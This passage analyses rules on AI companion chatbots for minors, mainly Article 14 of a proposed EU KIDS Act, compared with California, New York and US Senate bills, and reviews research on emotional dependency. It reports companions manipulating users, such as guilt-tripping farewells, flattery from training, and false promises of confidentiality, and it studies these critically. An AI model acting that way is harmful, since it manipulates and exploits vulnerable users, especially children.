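In its commentary on SB 243, ZwillGen presumed that this wording was meant to cover most general-purpose language models on the market. Eichen and Leong, writing for the same firm in September 2026, say more cautiously that it is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. They read it as covering only systems that can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when prompted.

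On 10 September, a week before the Commission published its proposal, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces California's SB 243 rules for minors with stricter ones. It keeps SB 243's definition and exclusions and adds exclusions for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education and employers that provide one to their staff. Under SB 243, an operator that knew a user was a minor had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators that admit children will have to assess risks before release, publish a child safety policy and maintain a crisis protocol. They will also have to switch off persistent conversational memory by default, much as Article 14 would require in the EU.

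Complying with the memory rule could change whether a chatbot counts as a companion, since remembering is part of California's definition. The law probably still covers a product that switches memory off for children, because the system is still able to remember, but it might not cover one that removes the function for everyone.

New York's S-3008C defines AI companions more by conduct. A chatbot must do everything listed in the table to qualify, and its unprompted questions must concern the user's emotions. The state has since added a second law, S9051B, which deals mainly with features. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it restricts twelve categories of AI companion features for under-18s, including simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use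 of something a child confided the day before. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) adds chatbots that pretend to be human to the list. Providers will have to offer several methods of checking age, at least one of which does not rely on a government document. Brinsa writes that users get the child's version until they have shown that they are adults.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines an AI companion by whether the developer designed or marketed the chatbot to simulate a relationship. Gluck and Fryc note that bills of this kind usually pair the companion definition with a wider one for chatbots in general, which resembles the Commission's arrangement. As introduced, however, the GUARD Act would have barred minors from AI companions, so the companion definition would have determined which chatbots they were barred from using. That definition may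 have changed since Gluck and Fryc classified it in February, because the text published by the U.S. Congress shows that the Senate's judiciary committee struck out the original definitions section.

The all-purpose assistant from the earlier example shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose it remembers past conversations, replies warmly and is advertised for study and work, and the 14-year-old tells it about her loneliness.

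The chatbot is probably a companion chatbot under California law, however it is advertised, because it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The customer-service exclusion does not cover it.

Under New York's S-3008C, whether an assistant counts as an AI companion could depend on whether it asks about a user's feelings unprompted. An assistant that remembers a user and will talk about personal matters for as long as she likes still lacks one of the required behaviours if it only responds to what she brings up. It would have all of them if it opened the next conversation by asking whether she still feels lonely, though the provider could still argue that the product is an efficiency or research tool. On Brinsa's reading, S9051B leaves less room for doubt because its definition can reach general-purpose assistants.

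Under the GUARD Act's intent model, the assistant would most likely not count as a companion, because its provider neither designed nor marketed it as a friend. The fact that the girl treated it as one does not change that. It could still count as a chatbot under the bill's wider definition, but the ban on companions would not have applied.

The KIDS Act would cover the assistant however regulators interpret "companion", because the assistant would at least count as a general conversational chatbot. The American laws are more helpful on what to exclude, where the EU proposal is vague. They explicitly exclude customer service, and California has a usefully narrow exclusion for game characters, which applies only if the character sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A similar clause in the KIDS Act would exclude the blacksmith but still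 cover the character who asks about a player's parents.

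## What would providers have to change in their chatbots?

If a chatbot falls into either category, Article 14 determines most of what its provider has to change. It limits how the chatbot may act towards minors and what the chatbot may remember about them, requires the provider to assess risks, and makes access for the youngest children depend on parental tools.

These limits apply to every user by default, and a provider may lift them only for people it has established to be adults. A company could offer everyone a single product that meets the rules for minors, or add a second version for adults behind an age check. It could also try to keep minors out, but a minimum age in the terms of service is unlikely to achieve that. In the French survey that Galissaire reports, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions, although most of these services' terms restrict use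 by under-13s. In the Euronews opinion piece *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warned that companies could face new obligations even if they do not aim their services at children.

### Simulated relationships

Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh quotes it. A design feature might be an affection score that rises with use, and a system behaviour might be the chatbot telling users that it missed them. Because the provision says "likely", a regulator could act before a child is harmed, and a provider could not defend itself by showing that it meant well.

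The clearest candidates for removal are behaviours that make it hard for a child to leave. Roeingh mentions bots that act upset when a child goes, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the child away from other people. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo for New York's new chatbot law describes similar products, which simulate sadness when young users abandon them so that the users feel guilty and keep talking.

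Providers could keep much else, including a chatbot's name, its sense of humour and the comfort it offers after a bad day. But deleting a few manipulative lines might not be enough. Roeingh argues that the harm can come from a combination of constant availability, simulated affection, personalisation and reinforcement, none of which looks harmful in a single conversation. A provider would have to consider how these features work together over weeks, and testing for that is a separate problem.

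Age complicates the task further because, as Roeingh points out, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A provider could design for the youngest likely users, but 17-year-olds might then find the chatbot babyish. Or it could vary the chatbot's behaviour by age, but then it would need to know more about each user's age than whether they are over 18.

### Conversational memory

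A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next. With every new message, the surrounding software sends it the text of the current conversation. If a chatbot seems to remember earlier conversations, the software is also sending the model extra text, such as saved notes about the user or passages retrieved from old chats. A provider can therefore turn off this kind of memory without retraining the model.

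According to Roeingh, Article 14(1)(b) would require providers, by default, not to keep information from a minor's previous interactions or any analysis derived from them. Deleting the original messages would therefore not be enough if the system kept a note that the user is lonely or a score for their mood. Providers could still keep information that the minor's safety requires.

A chatbot's memory encourages attachment. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that recalls an argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear. Recital 32 lists two other risks of memory, the build-up of sensitive information and the reinforcement of harmful patterns.

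The rule limits use in later conversations, so a provider could perhaps still store old chats for the child to reread, subject to data protection law. It is less clear when one conversation ends and the next begins. The provider of a single-character app such as Replika could claim that six months of messages are one conversation. The rule would then achieve nothing for the products where memory matters most. Recital 32 would help a regulator reject that argument, because it is about what builds up over time, however the app divides the chat.

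The main objection to the rule is that memory is often just useful. A pupil who uses an assistant for French would have to explain every evening which chapter the class has reached. A child with dyslexia might have to ask for short sentences each time. These problems arise mostly with general conversational chatbots, where the risk of attachment is probably lower, but the rule is the same for both categories.

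Lawmakers could reduce the drawbacks of limiting a chatbot's memory by restricting only some kinds of information. New York's law, as Brinsa describes it, restricts the use of something a child confided the day before, which would seem to still allow the use of information about French homework. But children mix the two. A boy asking for help with fractions may add that his father calls him stupid, and the provider would need a way to determine which part of the message the chatbot may use the next day.

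The words "by default" may offer another solution, since a default setting can be changed. If a guardian had to switch memory on, the pupil and the child with dyslexia could have it. If the child could do it with one tap, a companion might ask them to, perhaps by saying that it would love to get to know them better. That request could breach the rule on simulated relationships, but an explicit ban on such requests would be safer.

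### Risk checks before and after release

Providers would have to evaluate the risks before placing a system on the market and monitor them afterwards. For the initial evaluation, a company would have to judge whether its product is likely to create dependency before any child has spent months with it. It could run long simulated conversations and look for the behaviours described above, but it could not observe real attachment.

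Monitoring is therefore the more informative check for this kind of harm. A provider could look at whether some children return more and more often, stay later into the night or mention other people less. This need not conflict with the memory rule, because the provider would study the records without using them in the chatbot's replies. It would still mean closely analysing children's private conversations, which data protection law restricts.

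Chatbots also change after release. A provider may replace the underlying model without changing the app's name or appearance, and a reserved character may become effusive as a result. Unless such a change triggers a new evaluation, monitoring may be the only way to notice it.

According to Roeingh, micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring duty but not from the rest of Article 14. Under the EU's usual definition, these are firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The exemption is much narrower than the one in the DSA, whose article on minors does not apply to such firms.

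Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) reports an industry insider's warning that more digital rules could make it harder for smaller European developers to compete. Continuous monitoring needs staff and data systems that a firm of ten people may not have.

Headcount is a poor guide to risk, because a few developers can rent a language model from a large company, write some characters and reach many teenagers. Such a firm would still break the law if its app was likely to create dependency, but it would have no duty to check whether users were becoming dependent. A threshold based on how many minors use the app would fit the risk better. Alternatively, small firms could have a lighter duty, such as reviewing complaints and a sample of long-running chats every few months.

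### How children come across a chatbot

Roeingh writes that a service with an embedded chatbot may not activate it automatically for minors, display it prominently, or encourage minors to use it, and that opting out must be easy.

This would require many services to redesign their interfaces. The chatbot could not appear at the top of a minor's list of chats or start a conversation with a new user. Suggested questions above the keyboard and badges showing an unread message from the bot would be hard to justify. A teenager who looked for the chatbot could still switch it on.

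These rules could affect more young children than the rules for dedicated companion apps. In the French survey, 23% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used generative AI built into social media, compared with the 16% who used companions, according to Galissaire. Before the proposal, the European Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA that building chatbots and companions into platforms could worsen existing risks to minors and create new ones.

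Some services host a chatbot that another company supplies. A game studio, for example, controls where the chatbot appears, but its supplier may control what the chatbot remembers and how it talks, including how clingy it is. Neither company could then make every change alone, so the final text would need to specify which of them bears each duty. Otherwise, each could blame the other.

Galissaire writes that Article 14 requires access to companions for children under 13 to be "enabled and controlled through parental tools". The chatbot would stay off until a guardian switched it on, so a provider would need a way to link the child's account to the guardian's and to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. She thinks the main responsibility should remain with the companies that design the systems. The duties on design would apply whatever a parent permits.

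### A lonely 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old boy uses a companion app built around a single character. At his age, he doesn't need a parent to enable it. On Monday he tells the character that he ate lunch alone again and feels lonely.

During that conversation the companion can use everything he says. It may sympathise, ask what happened, and help him think of someone to sit with or draft a message to a classmate. It risks breaching Article 14(1)(a) if it presents itself as the solution, for instance by telling him it understands him better than his classmates ever will.

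The provider might want to send a notification that night. If it mentioned his bad day, it would use Monday's conversation, so the memory rule would probably prevent it. "I'm thinking of you" would use nothing he had said, but it would simulate a relationship. A plain reminder to open the app is harder to judge. Article 9's rule against notifications that pull minors back covers social media and video-sharing platforms. For a companion, a regulator would instead have to ask whether the reminders contribute to dependency.

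On Tuesday he comes back. The table shows some things the companion might say and how Article 14 would probably apply to each.

| What the companion says on Tuesday | Uses Monday's conversation? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi, what would you like to talk about?" | No | Allowed |
| "You felt lonely yesterday. Was lunch any better today?" | Yes | Not allowed by default |
| "I missed you. I'll always be here for you." | No | Risky, and a likely breach if the companion often talks this way |
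| "Please don't go. I get so sad when you leave." | No | Likely breach |
| "Is there anyone at school you'd like to get to know?", after he says he is lonely again | No | Allowed |

The third and fourth messages don't require memory, so a provider could switch memory off and still break the rule on simulated relationships. A thoughtful teacher might send the second message, and it would probably do the boy some good. The memory rule would still exclude it because of the cumulative effect such messages may have over months.

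If a teenager asks whether the companion remembers what he said, it should tell him that it does not use earlier chats with people under 18. The companion can still respond to anything he chooses to repeat. Some teenagers will find repeating themselves tiresome and use the app less. Others may be hurt when a character they confided in greets them the next day as if nothing had happened, so the provider should probably explain the limit before they confide anything.

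### The same two days with suicidal thoughts

Suppose the boy says on Monday that he has been thinking about suicide. On Tuesday he writes only that he is tired and wants everyone to leave him alone. Given what he said on Monday, the chatbot should ask him directly whether he is safe and help him reach a crisis line or an adult he trusts. Without any memory of that conversation, it might treat Tuesday's message as a sign of an ordinary bad mood.

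A companion's memory can strengthen a child's attachment to it, but can also protect the child. Roeingh calls this the memory paradox. The Commission anticipated the problem, and the safety exception would let the companion use what a child disclosed in an earlier conversation.

This exception would be hard to build. The companion can use Monday's disclosure on Tuesday only if the system detected it on Monday, saved it and linked it to the boy's account. The provider cannot know in advance which child will say something like this, so it would have to check every minor's conversations for signs of danger. Meineck sees this conflict with privacy in Ireland's proposed recital 32b, which would also have providers warn guardians.

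Detection will also go wrong. Tech Policy Press explained in 2025 that suicide-prevention systems in chatbots look for verbal or emotional cues, so they can miss real distress. They can also react to harmless messages, which can upset people or even bring in the authorities. Memory would make such mistakes last longer. A boy who quotes a bleak song lyric could face questions about suicide the next day and, if the provider followed Ireland's recital, a conversation with worried parents.

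Even when the system is right, it is unclear how much of what the boy says it may use. If he said he felt this way because of a fight with his father, that detail could matter a great deal to his safety, especially if the system is about to alert his father. It is also the kind of sensitive information that Recital 32 addresses. The provider would also have to decide whether the companion may still bring up the disclosure a month later, when the boy wants to talk about football.

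Some dangers, like dependency itself, show only across many conversations. In the loneliness example, eating lunch alone on one day is no emergency, but it may well be one if the same boy sounds a little more hopeless on each of ten evenings. A system that discards each conversation as harmless will never detect that trend.

Providers could keep a safety record separate from the companion's ordinary memory. It would hold only signs of serious risk, expire after a set time, and be used only to change how the system responds to a possible crisis. The character could not use it to seem closer to the user. The safety exception allows this design but does not clearly require it. Parliament and the Council could add that requirement, which would answer part of the privacy objection while keeping the protection.

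### Agreeable behaviour that comes from training

Much of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend comes from its training. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text. Typically, people or other AI systems then compare possible replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. People often like replies that are warm and agree with them, so the model can become flattering without anyone planning it.

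Roeingh objects that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, which could leave some causes of the risks the proposal is meant to prevent unaddressed. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* lends this concern some support by tracing chatbot harms to the underlying models as well as to design features.

Article 14(1)(a) narrows the gap because it covers system behaviours as well as features. A provider whose chatbot flatters children into dependency would be in breach whether the flattery came from training or from a written instruction. Regulating the result also makes the rule less likely to become outdated, because training methods change quickly.

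A problem remains when the company that offers the companion did not train the model. A small app developer can instruct a rented model to be less effusive and can filter its replies, but it may not be able to remove the tendency, or even know how the model was trained. The duty would then fall on the firm with less control over the cause. Commercial pressure makes this worse. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, argued before the proposal that advertising-funded chatbots reward dependency and extreme agreeableness.

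*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's list of prohibited behaviours towards minors includes "flattery or sycophancy". This gives developers a specific behaviour to test for, without having to predict which users will become dependent. The article also raises the question of where ordinary encouragement ends and prohibited flattery begins. A chatbot that tells a struggling pupil her second draft is better than her first may be flattering her or giving an accurate assessment.

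A more modest change to the proposal would extend the risk evaluation. Providers would have to test how readily a model agrees with or flatters young users, and model makers would have to give app developers the information they need for these tests. This would address the behaviour at its source without prescribing how to train a model.

### What campaigners and industry want

The Future of Life Institute's December 2026 feedback is the fullest response on chatbots. Its five recommendations aim for clear definitions and for protections that are independently verified, enforceable in practice and directed at the most serious risks. The institute considers existing EU law inadequate on two dangers in particular, emotional dependency and harmful responses to a child in crisis.

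Independent verification would be a substantial change because the proposal, as Roeingh and Galissaire describe it, leaves the risk evaluation to the provider, which has an obvious interest in finding its product safe. The Future of Life Institute's model law for US states, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), would require independent safety testing before release for any conversational AI that minors will foreseeably use. It would also place a duty of care on both developers and operators, so a model's developer would share responsibility with a company that rents the model for its app. A similar rule in the EU would close most of the training gap.

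The cost of independent testing would be hardest on small firms. But these firms would not have to monitor their products after release, so the check before release would matter more for them. Outside testing could reasonably start with dedicated companions, because their providers are selling a relationship, and extend to other chatbots once there are testers and agreed methods.

Children's-rights groups broadly support the proposal. In October, Eurochild, a European network of such groups, called it a necessary step. In November, its Danish member Børns Vilkår wrote of an "attachment economy" in which chatbots exploit children's need for connection, and argued for stronger safeguards for children's privacy and well-being.

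Critics of chatbot regulation in the United States have made arguments that would also apply to Article 14. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF a month before the Commission's proposal, objects to rules that rely on age verification, vague definitions of harm and the idea of online addiction. It calls such methods too restrictive and says they at least inconvenience adults.

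The complaint about vagueness is fair, and the Future of Life Institute has also called for clear definitions. A developer reading "likely to create emotional dependencies" cannot easily tell whether a good-night message is acceptable. A closed list of banned behaviours would be clearer, but companies could work around it, and it would miss harm that builds up from individually innocent messages. It would probably be better to keep the general rule and add examples of behaviour that always breaches it, such as pleading with a child not to leave or discouraging them from seeing friends. Article 9 already combines a general rule with named designs, and Article 14 could do the same for chatbots.

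## Can emotional dependency on a chatbot be measured?

Researchers can measure adults' self-reported dependence on a chatbot and how strongly a chatbot encourages people to keep talking. They can't yet reliably predict from a chatbot's behaviour how dependent its users will become, and the evidence on children is even more limited. Article 14 would require providers to make that prediction when they judge whether a design is "likely to create emotional dependencies".

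### Dependency, attachment and heavy use

Attachment is an ordinary part of close relationships. According to attachment theory, as summarised in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people become attached to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable. A chatbot can easily seem both, because it is available at any hour for little or no money and users need not worry about annoying it. A child who grows fond of a companion is reacting normally and may come to no harm.

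Dependency involves harm or a loss of control as well. Some researchers describe it in terms borrowed from the study of addiction. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of parents' and teenagers' posts on Reddit, cites research on the site's Character.AI forum that found four such signs in users' accounts:

- **Conflict:** the chats get in the way of other parts of life.
- **Withdrawal:** the user feels distress on stopping.
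- **Tolerance:** the user needs more and more of it for the same effect.
- **Relapse:** the user goes back after deciding to quit.

Users on the forum also reported harm to their sleep, schoolwork and offline relationships. Many had started using chatbots for support or creative play.

Time spent is a poor substitute for these signs. Suppose a 15-year-old boy writes fantasy stories with a chatbot for three hours a day and forgets about it on holiday. A girl of the same age talks to a companion for 20 minutes a night, has stopped confiding in anyone else and panics when the app is down. Ranking them by time spent would wrongly make the boy seem more dependent.

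### Ways to measure dependency

Most studies measure emotional dependency with questionnaires. In a joint 2025 trial, OpenAI and MIT used the ADS-9, a short scale of affective dependence scored from 1 to 5 (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). Psychologists developed the scale for relationships between people, so a score may not mean quite the same thing when the partner is a chatbot.

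Questionnaires can also mix attachment and reliance with harm. Participants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) rated statements about becoming emotionally attached to AI, using it as a primary source of emotional support, and having problems with other people because of it. Only the last describes harm. Dependence related to withdrawal rose by about 18% in one of the study's two groups, while the sense of failing to cut down rose by about the same amount in the other. A single overall score could have hidden that difference. The evidence for the increase in the second group was fairly weak (p = 0.040), especially since the study measured several kinds of dependence.

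Providers already have usage logs, which avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own habits. The logs show when and how long someone chats, but not why.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) sorts the risks that appear in people's chats with companions and looks at which ones occur together. Emotional dependence coincided with relational harm 25 times, the third-highest count of any category. It often meant turning to the companion more and more for reassurance or help with personal difficulties. One participant was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That remark might indicate dependency, but it might just as well come from a lonely person who would have been worse off without the chatbot.

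How people react to losing access to a chatbot may be the best sign of dependency, but researchers rarely get to observe it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research in which Replika users described intense feelings of loss after company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot. Deliberately doing this to children for research would be hard to justify, but the KIDS Act could do it unintentionally, because providers would have to turn off conversational memory for minors who already have a companion. Providers should probably warn these children well in advance, and researchers would learn a lot from following how they react.

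### Experiments with adults

The largest experiment is the OpenAI and MIT trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in full. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups of about 109, and each group used a chatbot for four weeks. The groups differed in how they communicated with it (by text, through a neutral voice or through a more engaging voice) and in whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

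The trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper reported several such effects, and some accounts of the trial may still repeat them. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

The researchers did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot, so this link doesn't show that chatting more caused the harm. People who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Participants who had used companion apps before also ended the trial with higher dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.12), as did those who trusted the chatbot more (0.13). These associations are modest on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers present them as ideas for further experiments.

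The chatbot's behaviour, however, varied considerably between versions. According to automated classifiers, the engaging voice version ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The text version was more likely to suggest social activities and remind users of the value of human connection. Yet these differences did not lead to detectable differences in dependence. This complicates Article 14, because a provider might measure its chatbot's behaviour accurately and still not know how it affects people.

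The trial may have been too short to detect such effects. It also used a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed to act as a partner or beg users to stay.

A smaller experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people either to chat with the companion Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. The researchers expected people with a stronger desire for connection to see the chatbot as more human, and expected it to then affect their human relationships more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later.

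This is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. It is less informative about emotional dependency, since a person can play a word game every day without caring about it. The participants were also assigned to use Replika, whereas regulators worry most about people who seek it out.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users try to leave. Five of the six major apps it audited answered some farewells with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something.

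They then tested these tactics experimentally. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Depending on the condition, the chatbot either let them go or used one of five tactics:

- complaining that they were leaving too soon
- acting emotionally neglected ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!")
- pressing them to respond
- playing on their fear of missing out
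- describing itself as physically holding them back

Afterwards, participants rated how the reply had made them feel, including their guilt about leaving and their curiosity about what the chatbot would say next. The tactics significantly increased engagement.

Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's reply, this is good evidence that manipulative farewells cause people to stay longer. But the study covered only a single conversation and sampled the general population, and someone who stays a few extra minutes out of curiosity isn't dependent. There is still a strong practical case for banning such replies, because testers can identify them easily and removing them takes away nothing useful.

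### Longer studies and the evidence of benefit

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained use of the chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced interaction with other people appeared to explain the link.

A year is much closer than three or four weeks to the timescale on which dependency might develop, but the study did not randomly assign participants, and 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. The results would look too bleak if users who had happily moved on were the least likely to reply, or too good if the most troubled users dropped out.

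Short-term results are often more positive. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. Structured mental health programmes with chatbots also reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. But the review also describes a paradox in which people turn to companions because they are lonely, and continued use can deepen their disconnection from others.

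*Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group of companion users, whom researchers called "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. These users would count as a success in a satisfaction survey, but they might be evidence of a breach under Article 14.

Loneliness may also be a reason people use companions rather than an effect of using them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review, reports research in which 90% of students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. These figures alone don't show that Replika made the students lonely. The review suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. Taking the app away from such students might do more harm than letting them keep it, unless they had other support.

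### What studies of young people add

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) points out that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. Its survey of the research calls the evidence on adolescents uneven, and the evidence on mental health and emotional support underdeveloped. Effects may be stronger in teenagers because they are more sensitive to what others think of them and are still learning to regulate their emotions, but this would still have to be measured. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, older adults ended up slightly more dependent than younger ones, although concern about children might lead one to expect the opposite.

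Gallup's November 2026 survey, conducted with the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, is the largest recent source on young people. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. It says it cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship.

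About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries they tended to give their AI companionship a medium rating. These results give little support to the idea that young people are replacing their friends with chatbots. Ratings varied widely between countries, however. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

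The age range is a drawback for the KIDS Act because it leaves out everyone under 15 and mixes minors with adults up to 22. Using AI as a companion is also a much weaker criterion than depending on it.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC cite an American survey in which nearly one in five teenagers said that they "or someone they know" had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. If one pupil in a class of 25 has an AI boyfriend and tells the others, all 25 can truthfully say yes, so the survey doesn't show how many teenagers have had such a relationship themselves.

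Two studies of Reddit posts describe how young people rely on AI companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) identifies 53 topics in discussions relevant to teenagers. These include support, exploring an identity and rehearsing a relationship, as well as dependence and disruption to social and academic life. *What Parents Can See* finds that adolescents are at least as aware of the risks as parents are, and raise some that parents miss. It also classifies the benefits, which research focused on risks tends to neglect. Neither study can show how common dependency is, because people who post about companions are not typical of all users. The second study suggests, however, that a test based on parents' reports would miss a good deal.

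The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had fallen in love with one of its chatbots, and other families have since brought similar claims. But an allegation in a lawsuit does not establish what caused a death, and lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* describes the documented emotional harms as correlated with chatbots and calls the scientific evidence on minors limited. Most of the cases it covered involved intimate or romantic conversations or mental health support.

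### The Commission's evidence

Roeingh cites the European Commission's staff working document on the proposal, SWD(2026) 681, when discussing problems that may become apparent only across many innocuous interactions. This describes how harm might arise, but the Commission would need studies that follow children over time to show how often it does.

Much of the scientific input came through the expert panel on child safety online. Von der Leyen said the panel's report would be the direct basis for the proposal, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The panel first met on 5 March 2026 and examined the evidence on social media and the wider digital environment, according to its report, published by the European Commission. It last met on 16 June. The year-long study of Character.AI users came out in September and the Gallup survey in November, so Parliament and the Council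 can draw on research the panel did not have.

The lack of proof does not by itself rule out Article 14. Lawmakers often regulate risks to children before they are precisely measured, and waiting for a ten-year study would leave children exposed to any harm in the meantime. But weak evidence is a good reason to start by restricting chatbot behaviour that has little value to users, such as guilt-tripping them when they leave, and to be more careful about restricting features that also help them.

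### BEUC's tests of three apps

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI over six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026. The testers invented a vulnerable user for each app and chatted for about 30 minutes at a time, without a fixed script.

| | Replika | Character.AI | My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user | Mark, who wants a girlfriend-like companion | Maya, who seeks advice on mental health and an abusive relationship | Anna, a minor |
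| Features that bring users back | Daily rewards, and a level that rises as the user sends messages | Reminder emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity | On by default and pinned to the top of the chat list |
| Kind of relationship | Became romantic while still set to "friend" | A "therapist" character presented itself as adequate support | Refused flirting and romance |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Gave helplines and other emergency resources | Did not refer the user to emergency help | Gave crisis resources, but sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly |

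Replika had the most features that encourage attachment. It gave more points for longer messages and pressed Mark to subscribe at moments of emotional or sexual intimacy. When he talked about violence towards women in a romantic context, it began to validate his feelings instead of challenging him. Character.AI's "therapist" assured Maya that their conversations would stay confidential even when she described serious danger.

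My AI was the most restrained in conversation, but it appears among the user's friends, and Article 14 would prohibit that kind of prominence for minors in the services it covers. A test based only on what a chatbot says would not have detected this placement.

The testers also hinted during chats that they might be younger than they had declared. Character.AI and My AI carried on as before, while Replika asked users to confirm they were over 18.

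These tests are useful for finding design problems, but they can't rank the apps fairly. Each invented user tried only one app, so the tests don't show how My AI would have treated Mark or how Replika would have treated Maya. Replies also vary from one attempt to the next, and companies update their models often. Only one of the users, Anna, was a minor. Because the users were fictional, the tests couldn't measure whether anyone became dependent.

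### How a provider could test before release

A better test would keep BEUC's long conversations and add comparisons. It could work like this:

1. The provider creates simulated users who differ in age and circumstances, such as a lonely 11-year-old and a 17-year-old with close friends. Each has weeks of conversations with the chatbot, and the provider repeats the whole series several times because replies vary.
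2. At set points, the simulated users do things that might provoke clingy behaviour. They say goodbye, mention a new friend, announce that they will delete the app or ask whether the chatbot loves them.
3. Automated classifiers score the replies, and people who do not work for the provider check a sample.
4. The provider repeats the test with one feature changed, such as memory or the character's personality, to see how much that feature contributes.
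5. Consenting adults then use the different versions for several weeks and answer questions about dependence, loneliness and contact with other people.

Most of the tools for measuring emotional dependency already exist. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, one set of classifiers scored each chatbot message on 18 kinds of helpful or improper social behaviour, including empathy, suggestions to see other people and advice against seeking professional help. A benchmark based on these classifiers would show whether an update had made a chatbot more likely to encourage dependency, but not the score at which a child becomes dependent. Any pass mark would therefore be a matter of judgement.

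The categories in *From Reliance to Overreliance* apply to users' messages rather than the chatbot's. In one message, a participant told a companion that it seemed "no longer as invested in our relationship". A chatbot has no real users before release, so methods that look for such messages are better suited to monitoring it afterwards.

The last step, the human trial, is the hardest to do well. Suppose dependence scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points between two versions of a chatbot, a provider would need about 1,000 people in each group. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce that number, but the trial would still be too large for most small developers.

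An average can also hide a large increase in dependence among a few children. If a feature raised dependence by three points for one child in 50 and had no effect on the others, the average would rise by only 0.06 points, which a trial could easily miss. Providers should therefore look at the highest scores separately and include enough lonely or distressed users to draw conclusions about them.

Even a perfect trial with adults would not show whether chatbots cause dependency in children. Researchers could include older teenagers, with their own and their parents' consent and a clear plan for stopping if someone got worse. But few ethics committees would approve giving an 11-year-old a chatbot that the researchers suspected of causing dependency.

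### What only time would show

Some questions take months or years of follow-up to answer. A 13-year-old who relies on an AI companion during a bad term may drop it once she makes friends, or may stop trying to make them. A survey taken during that term would give the same result in both cases. Follow-up would also show whether the early relief from loneliness lasts and whether teenagers who practise difficult conversations with a chatbot go on to have them with people.

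Providers could learn about cause and effect by introducing safer designs in stages. If a company planned to stop sending companion notifications to teenagers, it could do so for a randomly chosen half of them three months early and compare the two groups. No child would get a riskier product than before, and the company would have better evidence than usage logs alone.

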